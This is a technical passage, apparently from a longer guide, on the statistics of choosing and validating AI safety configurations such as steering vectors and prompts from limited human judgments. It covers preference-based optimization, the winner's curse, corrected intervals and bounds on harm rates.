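A comparison provides only one bit, so one might expect a search based on comparisons to need far more judgments than one based on numeric scores. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that the number needed to find a nearly best setting is of the same order for both. Their method works in rounds:

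1. Compare the two remaining settings whose relative quality is most uncertain, and repeat until the end of the round.
2. Estimate all the win probabilities from that round's comparisons, with a margin of error for each.
3. Drop every setting that would still lose to some other remaining setting even at the upper limit of its margin. Then start a longer round.

The uncertainty in step 1 depends only on which pairs the judges have compared, not on which candidates won, so the team can plan a whole round in advance and send it to the judges as one batch. With 1,600 comparisons in total, the four rounds would contain 40, 253, 637 and 670.

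Suppose the team wants to choose a setting that loses to the best one at most 50% + ε of the time. With a squared-exponential kernel, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, it grows as 1/ε^(2 + d/ν), where d is the number of dimensions and ν measures smoothness. For ν = 2.5, halving ε requires about seven times as many comparisons in a two-dimensional search over layer and strength, and 16 times as many in a search over five weights.

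These rates match known lower bounds for numeric scores. Kayal and colleagues call the match informal, because the lower bounds assume normally distributed errors and the Bradley-Terry model implies a different distribution. The match is plausible because the later rounds compare only settings of similar quality. For such settings, the win probability changes by about a quarter of any change in the quality difference, even when that difference is very small. Each comparison therefore acts like a noisy measurement of the difference, and the number of comparisons needed is only a constant factor larger than the number of scores.

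The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also assumes that the team knows the right kernel and an upper limit on how sharply quality can vary under it. In practice, a team has to guess both or estimate them from the same few judgments.

The order also leaves out large constants. One of them, κ, is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) across all pairs of settings, where p is the probability that one beats the other. It is 4 if all settings are equally good, but more than 22,000 if their qualities range from −5 to 5, because comparisons between very unequal settings have predictable results. An earlier bound by Barna Pásztor and colleagues grows with κ². Kayal and colleagues removed κ from the long-run rate by showing that, after a long enough first round, the only settings left beat each other between 25% and 75% of the time, which keeps κ below 6 for those settings.

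However, the first round contains only about √T of the T comparisons, and κ determines how long it must be. With 16 settings, a 5% allowed chance of error and win probabilities from 10% to 90%, the guarantee applies, by the paper's formula, only if the team plans more than a billion comparisons. The method may still work well with far fewer. In simulations, it had lower regret than Pásztor and colleagues' method on every test function. It also did better at choosing among 275 restaurants, using comparisons simulated from Yelp ratings.

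### When similar settings behave differently

If its kernel is wrong, a Gaussian process can give a wrong estimate with a small standard deviation. Suppose that in the worked example the model becomes incoherent at strength 2, and its true quality there is 2.0. After the first 25 grades, the estimate for strength 2 is 3.41 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so it is more than four standard deviations from the truth. Judging strength 2 would reveal the mistake. But if the only good setting is a narrow peak between two settings the team has tested, the search may never find it. Robertson and colleagues found such narrow peaks for some traits and broad regions of working settings for others.

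The shortcut for choosing layers also failed for 8 of 60 combinations of trait and model, noticeably worsening the result. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the vector for constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge worked best at layers 24 and 25. The shortcut excluded those layers, and the score fell by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Including layers chosen by a second measure of consistency halved the number of failures.

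The search space can also be wrong. When Han and colleagues used their safety vectors for reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 in arithmetic, compared with 61.6 with the reasoning vectors and 59.6 without steering. Adding a few irrelevant vectors to the right ones did little harm on average.

A team can test its kernel during the search by writing down a 95% range for each new batch's average before sending the batch to raters. If many averages fall outside their ranges, the length scale is probably too long or the assumed noise too small, and the team should rely less on neighbouring settings. The team needs this check because the Gaussian process's probabilities, unlike a confidence sequence, are only as accurate as its assumptions. If the candidates have no natural distance between them, as with 16 unrelated prompts, the team has to construct one. For the restaurants, Kayal and colleagues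 used lists of numbers that a language model produced from the text of the reviews. However, prompts with similar wording may not produce equally safe outputs.

### Searching many dimensions

With five values per dimension, two dimensions give 25 settings and ten give almost 10 million. Most of those 10 million are far from any setting the team has judged, so a rule that favours uncertain settings can lead the team to waste its judgments on them.

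Menn and colleagues instead search near the best setting found so far. One of their methods, TuRPBO, looks for new settings only inside a box around the current best. A new setting succeeds if the judge prefers it to the current best. The box grows after several successes in a row and shrinks after several failures. Two other methods use the Gaussian process to estimate which direction of change would improve the setting.

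The tests covered problems with up to 102 dimensions. Local search was most useful when there were many dimensions and quality changed steeply. On smooth problems, local search that started from two random settings could get stuck near a poor one and do worse than global search. TuRPBO had the best final results in two simulated robot-walking tasks when it started from the best of several hundred random attempts (five per dimension). Without such a start, purely local methods were less reliable. A safety team could start from a steering setting that already works reasonably well.

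Simulated judges made all the comparisons, and they were fairly accurate. On the standard test problems, their errors had a standard deviation of 10% of the range of quality. A judge would pick the better of two settings that differed by that much 76% of the time. If the true qualities in a steering search span two grades and individual grades have a standard deviation of 1, the team would need about 25 grades per setting to match that accuracy. At that rate, 1,600 judgments would cover 64 settings, which is enough for about six dimensions at the ten evaluations per dimension that Menn and colleagues used.

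### Judges whose standards change

Methods that learn from preferences assume that the judge's idea of quality stays fixed. Ou and colleagues point out that people may change their objective during a search, even when they are only comparing options. An optimizer would treat such a change as noise or as a real difference between settings.

Sharing evidence makes this problem worse, because an error at one setting spreads to its neighbours. Suppose the next batch in the worked example is 25 grades of strength 3, and the raters have become half a grade stricter since the first batch. The stricter grading lowers the estimate for strength 3 by 0.42, strength 4 by 0.37 and strength 2 by 0.25, but strength 1 by only 0.03. The change in the raters would then look like evidence that all stronger steering is worse.

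To correct for this, the team can include a reference setting in every batch and add a term to the model for each batch's strictness. With 25 grades of the reference in each batch, the estimated change in strictness between two batches has a standard error of 0.28 grades, so the team would still miss small changes. Having raters regrade some outputs would give a more precise estimate, if they don't remember their earlier grades.

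Comparisons cancel out a general increase in strictness, but not a change in what raters value. For example, a rater might prefer helpful replies at first, then favour cautious ones after reading several dangerous answers. The early comparisons would then measure a different hidden quality from the later ones. The team can reduce this risk by showing raters examples of the worst outputs before the search begins, and can check for a shift by repeating some early comparisons near the end. But with 50 comparisons each time, the win rate would have to change by about 28 percentage points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

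## How far can the winner's measured score be trusted?

A team usually wants to report how good its chosen candidate is, but the candidate's score in the trial tends to be too high. This is because a candidate is more likely to come first if its outputs happened to get unusually good judgments. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Suppose all 16 candidates have a true pass rate of 50% and each gets 100 judgments, so each observed rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 59%, which overstates the winner's true rate by about 9 points. The ordinary 95% interval around that score contains the true rate only if none of the 16 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.975¹⁶, or 67%.

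The relative error can be larger for harm rates. If all 16 candidates have a true harm rate of 10% and each receives 100 judgments, the lowest observed rate averages about 5%, half the true rate.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the winner's curse for teams that search for a good prompt and report its score on the same questions. All the prompts were equally good. With 500 questions, the best score was 1.5 points too high when a team tried three prompts and 4.0 points too high when it tried 50. In 94% of trials, a team that tried 50 prompts appeared to beat an equally good team that tried three. Using the same questions for every prompt reduced the error a little, because an easy set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect which prompt wins. If each prompt had answered separate questions, the best of 50 would have scored about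 4.9 points too high.

When one candidate really is better, the team can both overestimate the winner and incur regret by picking a worse candidate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these errors with an identity, in which the regret equals the amount by which the score overstates the winner's quality minus the amount by which it overstates the best candidate's quality. In the level problem, one candidate passes 50% of the time and 15 pass 40%. With 100 judgments each, the top score averages about 51.6%, only 1.6 points above the best candidate's true rate. But the winner is often a different candidate, so its true rate averages about 46.1%. The score therefore overstates the winner's true rate by 5.5 points on average, and the average regret is 3.9 points.

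### Why the losers can look worse than they are

Methods that drop weak candidates also make the losers' scores too low. Suppose 16 candidates with a true pass rate of 50% go through sequential halving. After 25 judgments each, the eight dropped candidates average about 42% and the eight survivors about 58%. The survivors then get 50 more judgments each, which brings their average down to 52.5%, but the dropped candidates get no more, so their average stays at 42%. A candidate's observed rate is therefore 2.5 points too low on average.

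Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under natural conditions whenever early results determine who gets more judgments. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for one candidate's bias:

bias = −Cov(observed average, number of judgments) / E[number of judgments].

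The bias is negative if a higher average goes with more judgments, as it does in halving.

Shin and colleagues also show that two other common practices, choosing the candidate with the highest average and stopping when a result looks impressive, bias the measured score upward instead. For example, if a team reads outputs until it finds a harmful one and then reports the observed harm rate, a true rate of 10% will look like 26% on average. The winner's measured score in an adaptive trial can therefore be too high or too low. A confidence sequence stays valid for any one candidate despite these biases, but it covers the eventual winner only if the team makes the sequences wide enough to cover all 16 candidates at once.

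These distortions matter when a team publishes the whole ranking or returns to a rejected candidate. They also exaggerate the winner's lead, since its score may be too high while the others' are too low.

### Fresh judgments for the winner

The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate, stop changing it, and collect new judgments of new outputs. The average of these judgments is unbiased because they weren't used to choose the candidate. This method works for any summary of the grades, such as the share of 1s, and doesn't require normally distributed errors.

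Holding back judgments to evaluate the winner leaves fewer for choosing it. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the resulting loss in simulations of JOBSTART, a US job-training experiment at 13 sites. Using half of the data to choose a site and the other half to evaluate it reduced the chosen site's true effect on earnings by about 26%. A safety team can usually do better, because it can collect the second set of judgments for the winner alone. If it held back 300 of its 1,600 judgments, it would have 81% left for the choice.

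JOBSTART also shows that disappointing results don't always come from the winner's curse. A centre in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but an attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites found no benefit. In the simulations, the best site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time, by a median of nearly $2,000. However, San Jose's lead in the real data was so large that correcting for selection hardly changed its estimate. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme's effect really did differ at the new sites.

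Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a more elaborate way to separate choosing from measuring. After a search for prompts, the team freezes a shortlist and sets aside a new pool of questions. It splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for every prompt and the other half to measure the average performance of the weighted mixture. SIREN averages the ten results and gives a confidence interval.

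Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets. The top prompt's score averaged between 1.0 and 3.1 points above SIREN's target, depending on the subject and search method. But most of this gap may arise because SIREN's target is close to the shortlist's plain average, and the best prompt may well be better than that. The target is near the average because its weights are proportional to exp(accuracy), so a prompt that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only 1.11 times as much weight. When each method was compared with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. That comparison treats the observed scores as the truth, though, so it can't show how much luck raised the top score. A team that will deploy a single prompt should measure that prompt on fresh questions.

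### Correcting the score without new judgments

If the team has already used all its human judgments, it can widen the interval so that it holds for all 16 candidates at once, and therefore for whichever one wins. Dividing the 5% error equally among the candidates increases the margin from 1.96 to 2.95 standard errors, or from about 10 points to 15 in the first example. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method that reduces this margin by assigning almost none of the allowed error to candidates too far behind to have had a real chance of winning. The margin is then roughly 2.24 standard errors if only two candidates are in contention, and close to the ordinary 1.96 if the winner is far ahead.

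These intervals are valid on average over all the candidates that might have won. Andrews and colleagues also give *conditional* intervals, which have the stated coverage among just those trials in which this particular candidate wins. The idea is that a winner's score can't be lower than the runner-up's, so its possible scores follow a normal curve with the lower part cut off. If the winner scored x, the runner-up scored r and the winner's standard error is s, the corrected estimate m satisfies

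Φ((m − x)/s) = ½ × Φ((m − r)/s).

This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. For a winner that scored 60% with a standard error of 5 points, the correction depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 48% to 70% |
| 55% | 58% | 40% to 70% |
| 58% | 53% | 13% to 69% |

When the winner's lead is narrow, the conditional interval is so wide that it is almost useless. In a second study by Andrews and colleagues, of neighbourhoods that improve children's later incomes, conditional intervals had an average width of 21.46 percentile points, compared with 1.13 for ordinary ones. Their *hybrid* intervals averaged 3.58. The hybrid method first computes a very cautious interval for all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional correction inside it. In the last row of the table, this would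 keep the lower limit above about 42%. Hybrid intervals give up the conditional guarantee, but Andrews and colleagues recommend them unless a team specifically needs that guarantee.

The conditional guarantee can also be harder to meet when a team has two good candidates. Suppose the team tests each candidate against the current model. Under a rule in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), the team can declare the winner better, with a 5% chance of error, if the smallest p-value is at most 5% of the second smallest. P-values of 0.0001 and 0.001 fail this test, even though 0.0001 is well below the 0.003 threshold set by the usual correction for 16 candidates.

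Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter conditional intervals by adding randomness to the choice. The safety team picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/(τσ)), where σ is the spread of the scores and τ controls the randomness. With 16 candidates and τ set to 0.036, the chosen candidate's observed score is on average at most a tenth of σ below the highest. In their simulation, conditional intervals without this randomness were almost six times as long. But a team may find it hard to justify deploying the second-best candidate because of a random draw.

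Shrinkage corrects the estimate by moving every score toward the overall average, and it moves them further when the scores are noisier. This works well if the candidates are nearly equal, but it can underrate a candidate that really is better. In the level problem, shrinkage would reduce a top score of 51.6% to about 43%, which is below the winner's average true rate of 46%. Berman and colleagues found that none of the corrections was best in every setting they simulated. Uncorrected averages worked best for choosing, since choosing benefits from using all the data. A team can therefore choose by the uncorrected averages and still report a corrected score.

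### The best candidate may not be safe enough

The winner may be unfit to deploy even if its score is accurate. The best of 16 candidates may still be too harmful, and the safest may refuse so often that nobody wants to use it. A common solution is to choose the most useful candidate whose harm rate is below a limit.

A team that grades outputs from 1 to 5 could rule out candidates that get a 1 on more than 1% of outputs, then choose the remaining candidate with the most 5s. Relabelling the grades can't change this choice, but the team can't tell from comparisons alone which candidates meet the 1% limit.

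Observed harm rates are an unreliable way to check whether candidates meet the limit, because selection favours those whose samples happened to contain few harmful outputs. Suppose the limit is 5% and ten of the candidates have a true harm rate of 8%. Each has an 18% chance of showing five or fewer harmful outputs in 100, so there is an 86% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit.

The team should instead require strong evidence that the harm rate is below the limit. With 300 fresh judgments of one candidate, it can allow up to eight harmful outputs and keep the chance of wrongly passing a candidate at the limit below 5%. A candidate with a true harm rate of 2% passes this test 85% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% passes only 45% of the time. The number of judgments needed depends on how far the candidate's harm rate is below the limit, not on the gaps between candidates.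 If sixteen candidates have harm rates near 1%, any of them would almost certainly pass, even though the team may be unable to rank them.

A betting test can finish sooner. If the team bets on a harm rate of 2% against the limit of 5%, its wealth reaches the threshold of 20 after 97 judgments with no harmful outputs. Each harmful output adds about 30 judgments to that total. The team can test the most useful candidate first and move to the next if the evidence goes against it. If the team is prepared to try three candidates, it should raise the threshold to 60 to keep the chance of accepting any candidate over the limit below 5%.

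Bandit methods can search for usefulness and safety together. A theorem in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) guarantees, with high probability, a candidate that is within ε of the best safe one and exceeds the safety limit by no more than ε, so a team with a strict limit must aim for a lower one. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a harder problem in which every trial must also be safe, as when finding the best drug for a patient. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) shows that its method for this problem needs extra samples because it has to explore cautiously. A team can avoid needing these extra samples if it tests outputs offline rather than on live users.

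### What 300 cases without a failure show

If a candidate's harm rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if all 300 cases are clean, meaning judged harmless, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n clean cases is about 3/n. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases. Even 1,600 clean cases for a single candidate leave a limit of 0.19%. One harmful output among 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

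A harm rate below 1% may still be too high. In a million conversations, it allows for almost 10,000 harmful ones.

The limit also depends on several assumptions:

- **The cases are independent.** If the 300 outputs come from 30 conversations, and all ten outputs in a conversation tend to be safe or harmful together, the team really has about 30 cases. The limit is then 9.5%.
- **The cases resemble real use.** A clean record on ordinary questions shows almost nothing about jailbreak attempts. If the team tests 150 cases of each kind, it gets a separate limit of about 2% for each, but a new kind of jailbreak may still succeed every time.
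- **The judges notice harm.** If they miss a fifth of harmful outputs, a clean record limits the true harm rate to about 1.25%.
- **The candidate's clean record isn't the reason the team chose it.** Suppose 16 candidates each have a harm rate of 3% and get 100 judgments. There is a 54% chance that at least one has no harmful outputs. The usual calculation would put that candidate's harm rate below 3%, so it would be wrong in more than half of such trials instead of 5%.

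### Dividing the 1,600 judgments

Every judgment the team saves for confirmation makes its choice of candidate slightly less reliable. For the level problem, a normal approximation gives the chance that sequential halving picks the wrong candidate, when each round uses only its own judgments:

| Judgments held back | Left for choosing | Chance of a wrong choice | Limit on harm rate after a clean record |
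|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 30% | none |
| 100 | 1,500 | 32% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1,300 | 36% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 1,000 | 44% | 0.5% |

Holding back 300 judgments seems a reasonable default. It increases the chance of a wrong choice by six points, but lowers the average true pass rate of the chosen candidate by only 0.6 points. In the close-rival problem, the chance of a wrong choice rises from about 6% to 9%. The held-back judgments give the team an unbiased estimate of the winner's pass rate, with a margin of error of at most 6 points, and a test of the winner's harm rate.

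The team also has to decide in advance what to do if the winner fails. If it edits the prompt to fix the failures, it has a new candidate, and the old confirmation judgments no longer count as fresh. If it wants to test the runner-up instead, it needs a second reserve of judgments. With two tests, each needs 367 clean judgments instead of 300 to keep the total chance of accepting a candidate with a harm rate above 1% at 5%. Together they would use 734 judgments and leave 866 for choosing.
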